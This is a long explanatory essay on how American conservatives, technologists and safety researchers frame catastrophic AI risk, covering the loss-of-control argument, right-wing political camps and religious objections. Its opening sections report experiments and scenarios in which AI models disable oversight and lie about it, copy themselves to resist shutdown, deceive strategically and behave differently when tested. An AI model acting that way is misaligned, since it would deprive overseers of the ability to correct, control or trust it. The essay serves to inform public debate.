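# How the American right frames catastrophic AI risk, compared with technologists and safety researchers

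## What researchers mean by catastrophic AI risk, and who speaks on the right

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society, whether through misuse, accident or systems acting on their own. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, all suggested that machines might escape human control. The risk became a political question in the 2020s and now divides the American right. Republican senators, broadcasters, investors and clergy argue over whether AI could destroy or enslave humanity, and over who would be to blame if it did.

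### The terms

A disaster is catastrophic because of its scale. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reserves the word "existential" for disasters from which humanity could not recover, including extinction and a permanent dystopia. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

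Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. It can fail in mundane ways. Researchers once trained a program to collect a coin in a game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved it, the program ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The example comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its glossary defines alignment more loosely, as acting in line with "human intentions, values, or norms", and does not specify whose. This omission matters in politics because a system perfectly aligned with one company or government could still do great harm to everyone else.

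Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. For example, a system might copy itself to outside servers whenever its operators tried to switch it off. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that control and alignment are separate properties. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but good enough safeguards might also contain a misaligned one. People could also lose control without an AI seizing it, by handing over one decision after another until nobody understands the whole. Researchers call this passive loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that AI could cause enough disruption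 for humans to lose control without any AI gaining it.

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. An AI that outdid the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a program that only beats every grandmaster at chess would not.

### Where the danger could come from

Hendrycks and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, sort severe risks by cause into four kinds:

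- Malicious use, where somebody sets out to do harm. In 2022 researchers took a system for designing medicines and rewarded it for toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, the nerve agent VX among them.
- An AI race, where rival companies or armies deploy unsafe systems because they fear falling behind, although none of them gains from the result.
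- Organisational failure, on the pattern of Chernobyl or the Challenger shuttle. A laboratory with a poor safety culture might leak a dangerous model or let thieves take it.
- Rogue AIs, where the system itself pursues a flawed goal, deceives its overseers or seeks power.

The current consensus document, the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), instead divides the risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, beside everyday unreliability, and treats racing as a pressure that makes the other risks worse rather than as a separate category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a similar scheme of misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, but lists race dynamics and accidents separately. The older, four-part version is more useful for comparing political arguments because each cause implies a different culprit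 and remedy. For example, someone who fears terrorists will want to restrict access to the strongest models, but that does little to address a race, which requires an agreement between the competitors.

### The standard argument for loss of control

Much of the public quarrel concerns the fourth kind of risk. Its best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it unless something unusual prevents that. The claim covers AI built with anything like present techniques and understanding. The steps of the argument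 follow, each with the main technical objection to it.

1. People can build AI far more capable than themselves. Nothing in physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones, as Lawfare's review puts the point. Objectors mostly dispute the speed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) collects the grounds for doubting that an AI could rapidly improve itself, among them diminishing returns, the difficulty of evaluating each improvement, and physical limits. If the objectors are right, people get more time to react, though the machines may still arrive.

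2. Nobody designs the mind of such a system. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs score well. Yudkowsky and Soares call the result "grown, not crafted". Against this, researchers can now examine some of a model's internal components and monitor its written reasoning for signs of trouble. The *International AI Safety Report* lists both methods, and still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

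3. Training therefore leaves the system with goals that its makers did not intend. The book's analogy is evolution: nobody watching natural selection at work could have predicted that it would produce a taste for ice cream, or the peacock's tail. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply from an AI company, dismisses the analogy as no substitute for evidence and complains that the book contains no theory that data could refute. The coin experiment does show unintended goals arising in a small system. It cannot show how far the goals of a much larger one would stray.

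4. Almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It presupposes a strongly goal-directed agent, and critics doubt that the tests reveal one. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs"; the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Uuk and colleagues caution that such results may reflect pattern matching under artificial prompts.

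5. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks Yudkowsky's scenario into separate claims. A system that can find security flaws reaches the internet, moves to computers that nobody watches closely, and improves itself until it can kill everyone. In the book, the deaths are a side effect of its pursuit of something else. Sceptics answer that intelligence is not the same as power, and that developers can restrict the access and permissions of a system they do not trust. That craft, known as AI control, is young, and commercial pressure works against the restrictions.

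6. There is no second try. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds two claims here: that the first lethal failure is final, and that misalignment stays hidden until control has already gone. The natural objection is that weaker systems fail first, and in plain view. In the evidence that the *International AI Safety Report* reviewed, models that misbehaved in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught. But models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test result is worth less than it was.

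If the conclusion depends on all six steps, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones hold. A reader who gives every step 90 per cent should give the conclusion 53 per cent, and one who gives every step 70 per cent should give it 12. The near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book requires near-certainty at every step. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer agrees with about half of what they say, but finds two unstated premises besides the three they defend and judges that the book proves less than it states. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complains that the book never fully explains some of its premises. Several researchers, however, think critics are wrong to treat the danger as one story in which every step must hold. If there are many separate routes to catastrophe, the odds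 of any single route understate the total risk.

Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that a system might need to escape control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the evidence on self-copying was mixed. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to the real world. The verdict is notably cautious given that three of the six researchers list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It will soon be outdated, because the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. The most dangerous abilities may be impossible to test realistically without creating the danger.

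Experts disagree about whether AI models show situational awareness, a grasp of what they are and whether they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues rate it "weakly implausible" because the evidence is, on balance, against it, as is the most rigorous study they reviewed. Two other studies reported signs of it but could not rule out that the models had memorised facts about themselves. The *International AI Safety Report*, however, treats the leading models as starting to show it reliably.

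### What technologists think

The people who build and finance AI disagree about its risks, and the heads of several leading companies warn of the danger while developing the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of their statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 per cent. Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The company argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so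 developers who worry about safety should be among those leading its development.

Some investors, most clearly Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, want AI developed quickly and regard the warnings about it as the hazard. *Why They Disagree* compares Andreessen's claims with Yudkowsky's and finds that the two differ as much over what counts as evidence as over what AI will do. Andreessen argues that the case for existential risk makes no testable prediction and contradicts itself, while Yudkowsky offers the escape scenario as a specific, testable moment of danger. More data will not easily settle this dispute, because each side would first have to accept the other's test.

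A third position belongs mainly to academics. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Both transformed society slowly because people and organisations needed time to change how they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to make society better able to absorb shocks, which separates them from both Andreessen and Yudkowsky. In November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani, they still expected the speed of change to depend on institutions.

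### What a frame is

Two people can accept the same facts about AI and still argue about different things. Political communication scholars explain this with the idea of a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects some parts of it and leaves out others. As Robert Entman defined it in 1993, a frame can name a problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four.

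*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares two manifestos, MIRI's *The Problem* and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It uses its own categories, but the material it quotes fits easily into Entman's four parts.

| | MIRI | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A superintelligence with goals of its own would wipe out humanity | Stagnation, and the abundance that people forgo |
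| Cause | Laboratories that do not take the difficulty seriously | Fear, pessimism and regulatory overreach |
| Judgement | Survival comes first | Building is a duty, and optimism a virtue |
| Remedy | A worldwide halt or strict limits, with an "off switch" | Free markets and faster technology |

The two columns differ on whether more powerful AI is the problem or much of the remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev also examined a third group, scholars who reject both futures and focus on present harms such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers. That group leans left, but populist conservatives, who distrust large companies and put workers, family and nation first, make some similar complaints about corporate power.

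### Three camps on the right

*How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an August 2026 essay by Luke Nicastro in The American Conservative, describes three camps on the conservative side of the debate.

The skeptics come mostly from the religious and populist parts of the movement. Nicastro includes Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah in this group. They fear for workers, families and local communities, and object to a small, unaccountable elite holding so much power. Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump strategist, calls the order he sees coming "technofeudalism".

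The techno-optimists want AI built and deployed as quickly as possible to find cures, grow the economy and beat China. Nicastro names Andreessen and David Sacks, the investor who served as President Trump's AI czar. The most eloquent spokesman, in Nicastro's view, is Dean Ball, who left the Trump administration and now works at OpenAI. This camp is the smallest, but it has money, energy and friends at the top of government.

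A pro-business middle camp sits between these two and includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. It dislikes regulation and usually sides with the optimists, but will make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their electricity. Nicastro names only one member, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, and describes him as honestly trying to balance competing interests. Nicastro attributes other members' position to apathy or ignorance. The essay predates the midterm elections of November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate, so the middle camp will have fewer votes from January.

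Nicastro offers the scheme as a rule of thumb, and some disputes don't fit it. Sacks, for instance, favours selling advanced American chips to Chinese customers, while conservative think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI oppose the sales. The scheme is a poorer guide to views on catastrophe, because the camps divide over AI in general and the worries Nicastro attributes to the skeptics are about jobs, children and concentrated power, not extinction. A conservative can be a firm AI skeptic and think Yudkowsky's argument absurd, or accept the argument and still want America to develop the technology first.

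Some people are both technologists and right-wing. Andreessen and Sacks are easy to classify because Nicastro counts both as techno-optimists. They also belong to the tech right, the investors, founders and officials allied with the right who want AI built fast and with few rules. Nicastro's essay does not mention Peter Thiel or Elon Musk, who are harder to classify. Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, shares the tech right's hostility to restrictions on technology, but defends it partly on religious grounds that few other investors would use. Musk is an ally of the president and also one of the company leaders who warn about AI while building it. It is safer to classify such people by the argument they make on a given occasion than to give each a single label. Musk's warning about civilisation then counts as a technologist's warning, even when a Republican audience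 cheers it.

### "Super Intelligence", the official name

On 29 September 2026, hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official documents. Trump told reporters, "We're using the word super because the other word is a fake word." Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which printed the order's full text, reports that the aim was to improve the public's increasingly poor opinion of the technology.

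The order has very little legal effect. It changes no statute, binds no private party and carries no penalty, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Trump's own language went further when he posted on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

Section 3 gives "Super Intelligence" exactly the meaning that federal law already gives "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. This definition covers spam filters and software that scores loan applications. Researchers, however, had long used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that exceeds human ability in almost everything.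 Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, therefore describes the change as a rebranding of AI with an existing term of art.

The two meanings are now distinguished in print only by a capital letter and a space, and they sound the same in speech. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning machines that could escape human control. Someone who applied the executive branch's definition would think the bill also banned spam filters. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the day of the order, could likewise be mistaken for an agreement about everything the order calls SI, but it is a set of voluntary commitments about only the most advanced models.

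The definition may not last. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities praised in the order. That deadline fell in late November. The order does not specify whether the proposal will become public, and only Congress can write it into law.

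## Why right-leaning figures took up the subject

Conservative broadcasters were talking about machines surpassing their makers well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some of their reasons are ideological: they think the technology threatens human nature, the family or the nation, or they find the researchers' case for loss of control convincing. Other reasons are political. Their audience already distrusts the companies that build AI, and attacking those companies is a way to fight rivals for influence with the president. Most of the people described here have both kinds of motive. Dates help to distinguish them, since someone who warned about AI years before the issue could win votes probably had other reasons for doing so.

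### The early voices

Glenn Beck, the radio and television host who founded TheBlaze, was among the earliest right-leaning figures to take up the subject. *Two interviews on future possibilities* (2025), a listing of his conversations with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, dates the first to May 2008. The second ran on Beck's television programme on 20 November 2012, the date his website gives for *Glenn sits down with renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2012). Kurzweil expects a "singularity" in about 2045, when technology will change so fast that it permanently transforms human life and people begin to merge with machines.

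Beck's 2012 book *Cowards* ends with a chapter on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to design better AIs would soon outstrip everyone. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, reproduces the chapter and some of its references, including a paper by Yudkowsky and several by his colleagues at the Singularity Institute (SI), later renamed MIRI. In a sidebar, Beck states the alignment problem much as MIRI would. He says people could no more negotiate with superhuman machines than chimpanzees can with people, and that no AI anyone then knew how to build would want what people want. The rest of the chapter is hopeful. Beck predicts that self-improving machines would easily cure cancer, and he sees officials and executives clinging to power as the obstacle. "The machines won't be the problem; humans will be," he wrote. A commenter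 on the post pointed out that Beck uses ghostwriters, so someone else may have read the papers.

But he made similar points on air. On 17 January 2013, he predicted that machines would surpass people in intelligence and compared technology to fire, which is useful until people lose control of it (TheBlaze, *How Are Advancing Tech, the 'Singularity' and Gov't Regulation All Connected?*, 2013). He told viewers that the answer "is not, should not and cannot be regulation", because technology would outrun any law, and that people would have to govern themselves. That November, TheBlaze (2013) still described him as a strong believer in Kurzweil's work.

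In October 2025 Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Bannon and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore among the other signatories. By then Beck had taken runaway machine intelligence seriously for at least 13 years. He changed his mind about the remedy, so a liking for regulation cannot have drawn him to the subject.

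Bannon came to the subject through his opposition to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and biological intelligence. The best dated record is *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, a collection of clips from his programme, "War Room", published by Media Matters, a left-leaning monitoring group hostile to him. On 24 February 2021 he promised to show viewers how transhumanism connected to the laboratory in Wuhan where, he said, experiments had created the coronavirus. Two days later he called transhumanism "a religion of the technocratic elite" and predicted that it would fail as communism had. His targets then were gene editing, robotics and implants more than AI. His objection to remaking human beings was ideological, but it was also politically useful because it fitted his audience's anger over the pandemic.

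Later in 2021 Bannon hired Joe Allen to cover the subject full time. Allen had worked as a rigger on concert tours and had a graduate degree from Boston University, where he studied religion through evolution and the science of the mind. Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* gives his title as the programme's "transhumanism editor". AI gradually became his main topic. His objection to it is largely religious, but he also speaks openly about the political value of the warnings. He told Transformer, in *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that he was never convinced AI would bring collective ruin, but that he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if exaggerated. Bannon put the political question more bluntly in an interview with Blaze Media, asking "Who controls the country?" and offering two possible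 answers, the tech bros and the American people.

Tucker Carlson took the subject to prime-time television by interviewing Elon Musk, who had called for a halt to AI development weeks before. They recorded the interview on 13 April 2023, according to a photo caption in Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023), and Fox News aired the first part on 17 April. Carlson asked whether AI could take control and reach a point where nobody could turn it off. Musk replied, "Yeah, absolutely," in the clip published by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could 'Absolutely' Take Control Of Civilization*.

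Carlson was more worried that AI would control people's understanding of reality. Promoting the interview that morning, he called this the deeper problem and said that AI "could be programmed to lie to us for political effect." In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, Musk also proposed a solution, a "TruthGPT" that he said would be unlikely to annihilate humans because it would find them interesting. This addresses Carlson's fear of a left-wing chatbot but does little about the loss of control that Musk had just described, because nobody knew how to ensure that an AI would keep the goal its makers gave it.

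### The grievance against Big Tech

Carlson's fear grew out of an older dispute over content moderation. Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts after the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and platforms took down posts that disputed official advice on COVID-19. John Ehrett (2026) recalls in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that Republicans spent years attacking the companies for suppressing conservative speech, hosting child abuse material and colluding with the Biden administration.

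Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the January 6 Capitol riot, now chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns against AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes her complaint that the "same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now want to develop dangerous AI unhindered. She reasons that these men abused a smaller power, so they should not have unchecked control of AI, which is a much larger one.

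This argument about trust holds whether or not an AI could ever escape its makers' control, so it does not support the claim that a superintelligence would kill anyone. A conservative whose only concern is distrust of the companies' current owners should be content once friendlier people own the machines. Some on the right also oppose AI safety because they remember censorship and suspect that AI safety is censorship under another name.

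### The tech–trad split

Then Big Tech joined the coalition. At Trump's second inauguration, in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Musk stood in a line behind him. Ehrett's June 2026 essay in The New Atlantis describes the bargain that technologists and traditionalists were then supposed to strike. Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in February 2025 that technology could serve the family by making it easier to work from home and cheaper to educate children. The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, appealed to both sides because conservatives wanted a smaller federal bureaucracy and founders wanted less red tape.

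Ehrett writes that the alliance formed and collapsed in the same year. He complains that technology companies' priorities now drive policy while access to abortion pills widens, online gambling spreads and a "new eugenics" gains ground in Silicon Valley. He thinks the collapse was inevitable because the partners disagree about what a human person is, and that the rush to build AI exposed the conflict.

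Ehrett's examples don't justify the word "inevitable." Most of them are policy defeats for social conservatives, and an administration that wanted to keep them happy could have given them some victories. Michael Toscano, who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed roughly that at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, when he urged the White House to set up places in government where the two sides could negotiate. Ehrett's argument is stronger on AI, because it is hard to compromise with people who would welcome machine successors to humanity, although they are only part of the tech right.

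The quarrel was already visible at that conference. *The right's looming war over AI*, by Brad Littlejohn in WORLD, reports that Hawley told the conference that AI "threatens the common man's liberty" on the same day that two dozen technology leaders dined with the president at the White House, a few blocks from the conference hotel, with Zuckerberg seated next to him. Rachel Bovard, one of the organisers, had opened the conference by declaring that there could be no "transhuman conservatism". Bovard refuses to repeat an older bargain, in which social conservatives allied with libertarians and largely left economic policy to them. A similar alliance with the tech right would leave technology policy to the investors.

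By January 2026 a Daily Signal reporter was telling Bannon's audience that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI. She set Andreessen's accelerationists against the other three, which included the populists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). The tone has since worsened. In September 2026 Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and a Trump donor, urged the administration and the industry to confront the "crazy populists", according to The Jerusalem Post. He also debated Allen in Dallas that month and lost, according to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

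Kremer's group is much gentler with Trump himself. In May it published an open letter, signed by Bannon and more than 60 others, thanking Trump for considering an order to vet dangerous models before release. "I know the president can be moved on issues," Kremer told Transformer. Her side wants to replace the technologists as the president's advisers, and attacking him would make that harder.

### How safety advocates sought conservative allies

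People who worked on AI safety were badly placed to join this argument. In *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), the technology company AE Studio reported a survey of alignment researchers and members of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. More than 98 per cent called themselves something other than conservative.

AE Studio's staff had spent months pitching alignment to Republican lawmakers. They dropped the demand for a slowdown and argued that a conservative approach did not need one. They also presented the problem as part of the contest with China, saying that an AI that escaped American control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would. They proposed a public–private research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project instead of regulation. AE Studio admitted that this was somewhat awkward, because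 it wanted the government to fund the same neglected lines of research that it pursued itself.

They still explained that developers do not understand how their models work internally and that capabilities grow as developers scale the models up, and they still presented extinction as the outcome to avoid. According to AE Studio, these explanations were what alarmed people, and they did so more reliably when the speaker added examples of poor security at the laboratories and theft by China. Nobody outside AE Studio has checked how many lawmakers changed their minds.

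Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made the most radical demand at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence research enforced by treaty. He moved quickly through the argument that AI could cause human extinction, since in his experience audiences find it speculative. He spent most of his talk arguing that even if humanity survived, superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion, and leave families living on welfare paid for by AI companies. He likened AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate, and called AI developers "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

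AE Studio and Miller both told Republicans that AI was dangerous, but they contradicted each other on whether America should speed up to compete with China. AE Studio said that America had to win the race by leading in safety as well as capability. Miller said that both countries were racing toward the same disaster, and that each would see the sense in stopping.

Changing an argument to suit its audience raises a question of honesty. A reader later asked Miller whether he, an evolutionary psychologist, really shared the conference's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller answered that he was an agnostic with no objection to embryo screening or modest genetic improvement, but that he opposed contempt for humanity as it is and the wish to replace it. His alarm about extinction seems sincere, since he puts the odds above 50 per cent, but the religious language reflected his listeners'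 beliefs more than his own. AE Studio had warned against feigning allegiance and wanted real conservatives to make the case.

Brendan Steinhauser helped to build the Tea Party and managed a campaign for Senator John Cornyn of Texas before becoming chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI. The group began advertising in June 2025 to build an alliance of right and left, according to the references in Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*. In autumn 2026, he and his wife Randan, who runs the group's outreach to churches, explained their approach to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. They talk about jobs, children and the duty to protect beings made in God's image, and Brendan presents safeguards as the way to reap AI's benefits. They also warn about losing control of AI. Randan said reading about that risk had moved her to act, though she had barely followed the subject two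 years before. Shapira doubted that gradual legislation and protests against data centres would work in time, but the Steinhausers see them as the way to build a coalition that could later regulate superintelligence.

Some figures on the right now put AI risk in their own political terms without the advocates' help. Gizmodo reported in *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'* that by September 2026 Allen was calling the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants". The phrase gives Trump voters someone to resent. It also makes the danger sound like competition for jobs and territory rather than a machine that nobody can switch off.

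### The Pro-Human Assembly

The most public result of the search for allies across party lines came on 15 September 2026, when Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that had organised the 2025 superintelligence statement, held the event for nearly 300 people. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had announced a third headline speaker, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. In March FLI had issued 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies must answer for its effects. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Bannon, Beck and Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing".

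Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon agreed up to a point, and both wanted tougher restrictions on AI companies. Sanders said that profit-seeking executives were making decisions the public had no say in. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

Sanders and Bannon differed most over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, and he promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and knowledge before turning to regulation at home, and to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. The United States could in principle pursue both policies, as it did when it signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while denying it technology. But Bannon and most Republicans fear a pause that binds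 only the United States.

Sanders and Bannon also described the problem differently. Sanders spoke of AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping control. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Bannon told the room, "We're not doomers," and criticized the arrogance of the men in charge. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. Bannon had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence 11 months earlier. He may take the danger more seriously than he likes to admit in front of his supporters, or he may have signed chiefly to stop the companies.

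The immediate response came from the left. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had already rejected a moratorium.

### Did safety money create the concern?

Several conservative outlets accuse the safety movement of manufacturing opposition to AI on the right. Jordan Schachtel made the charge most fully in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, using Humans First as his main example. "Astroturf" means a campaign that pretends to come from the grass roots. He argues that effective altruists wanted regulation, knew Republicans would not accept it from them, and so built a populist organisation fronted by conservatives. In June 2026, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* added the claim that Humans First used a left-wing network to set up its protests.

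Much of the factual basis is sound. In January 2026, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group that became Humans First. One of the group's organisers told NBC News, in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, that the centre incubated it and gave it a start-up loan. Members of the centre asked Steinhauser who could lead the conservative half, and he suggested Kremer. Between November 2022 and early 2024, the centre had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder rooted in effective altruism and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Those details come from Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

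A less useful figure comes from the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, which counted $5.9 billion of spending by the movement over six years. That total includes political causes, lobbying and grants of many kinds, and the share that reached conservatives is unknown. The size of the loan to Humans First is also unknown. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid it and declined to give the amount. The group did not answer a question about other donors.

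Kremer denies being anyone's front. She told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the centre before she arrived. But according to Transformer's chronology, the centre's staff were looking for someone like her at the start of the year, which makes the separation look less clean. Allen said he had "not been head-hunted and stooged". He left when the organisation dropped its left wing in April and became purely conservative, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was there as a disguise. The New Republic's *IT'S A GOOD THING* covers the same facts as Schachtel and describes them as coalition-building.

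The dates count heavily against the stronger version of the charge. Beck's chapter appeared a decade before the grants at issue, and Bannon attacked transhumanism on air 21 months before them. Schachtel concedes that the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Carlson's case is less clear, because Musk was an early backer of FLI, as CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* notes. So was the investor Jaan Tallinn, whom Beck had quoted in 2012. Safety researchers therefore influenced the right's ideas from early on, but they influenced Beck through papers that his book drew on.

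Money probably had more effect on what these figures ask for. FLI organised the statement that Bannon and Beck signed. It calls for a ban until scientists agree on safety, which is the kind of demand a researcher would make, and nothing like it appears in Bannon's 2021 broadcasts. According to The Verge, FLI co-founder Max Tegmark also invited the participants to the New Orleans meeting that led to FLI's declaration of principles. The industry funds politics too. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, published by the Center for AI Safety, reported a fund nearly ten times the size of those grants to the centre.

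At a Humans First protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July 2026, Transformer found more than 30 people from across the political spectrum. None of those interviewed knew much about the group beyond its name. The protesters' anger was plainly their own, but it was about the data centre in their town. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damaged relationships. If outside money has changed what the populist right believes, it has most likely done so by turning some of its hostility to AI companies into a fear of extinction.

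## The religious argument against building superintelligence

Some religious conservatives would oppose superintelligence even if it never harmed anyone. They object to what its builders are trying to do, so a guarantee of safety would not change their minds. In its fullest form the argument runs as follows:

1. God made people in his image, and their worth comes from that. A genius has no more of it than a newborn, and a machine has none.
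2. Someone who builds a greater mind in order to escape death and the limits of the body is claiming a place that belongs to God.
3. Once people have taken this step, they cannot take it back.
4. The step also lets evil in.
5. Building such a mind is therefore wrong, even if the engineering works.

The religious argument for prohibiting superintelligence rests mainly on the charge that building it usurps God's role, which conservatives usually bring against transhumanism as a whole. The claim that humans are made in God's image does not justify a prohibition by itself. Researchers define superintelligence by ability, and if ability has no bearing on worth, a machine that outdid everyone at everything would not diminish human dignity.

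Rachel Bovard, in her speech to the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, traced transhumanism to the Garden of Eden, where the serpent promised Eve that she would not die and would become like a god. Catholic Exchange, a devotional website, argues that the serpent was not exactly lying, because God had always meant people to become "partakers of the divine nature", but that he deceived Eve about how they would get there. On this reading, people can innocently wish to outgrow human limits, but they sin when they try to do it without God.

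Another religious objection is that transhumanists deny original sin, the doctrine that human nature is itself damaged. Juicy Ecumenism's *How Should Christians Respond to Transhumanism?* (2025) summarises a critique by a speaker named Bentz, who says they locate evil outside the person. If people are flawed only because their bodies confine them, then perfecting them is a software problem. Bentz also criticises the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who views people as "hackable animals". Kheriaty opens *AI and Transhumanism*, a talk at Hillsdale College, by citing the same phrase. Harari is an odd target, since his books describe transhumanist ambitions more than they recommend them.

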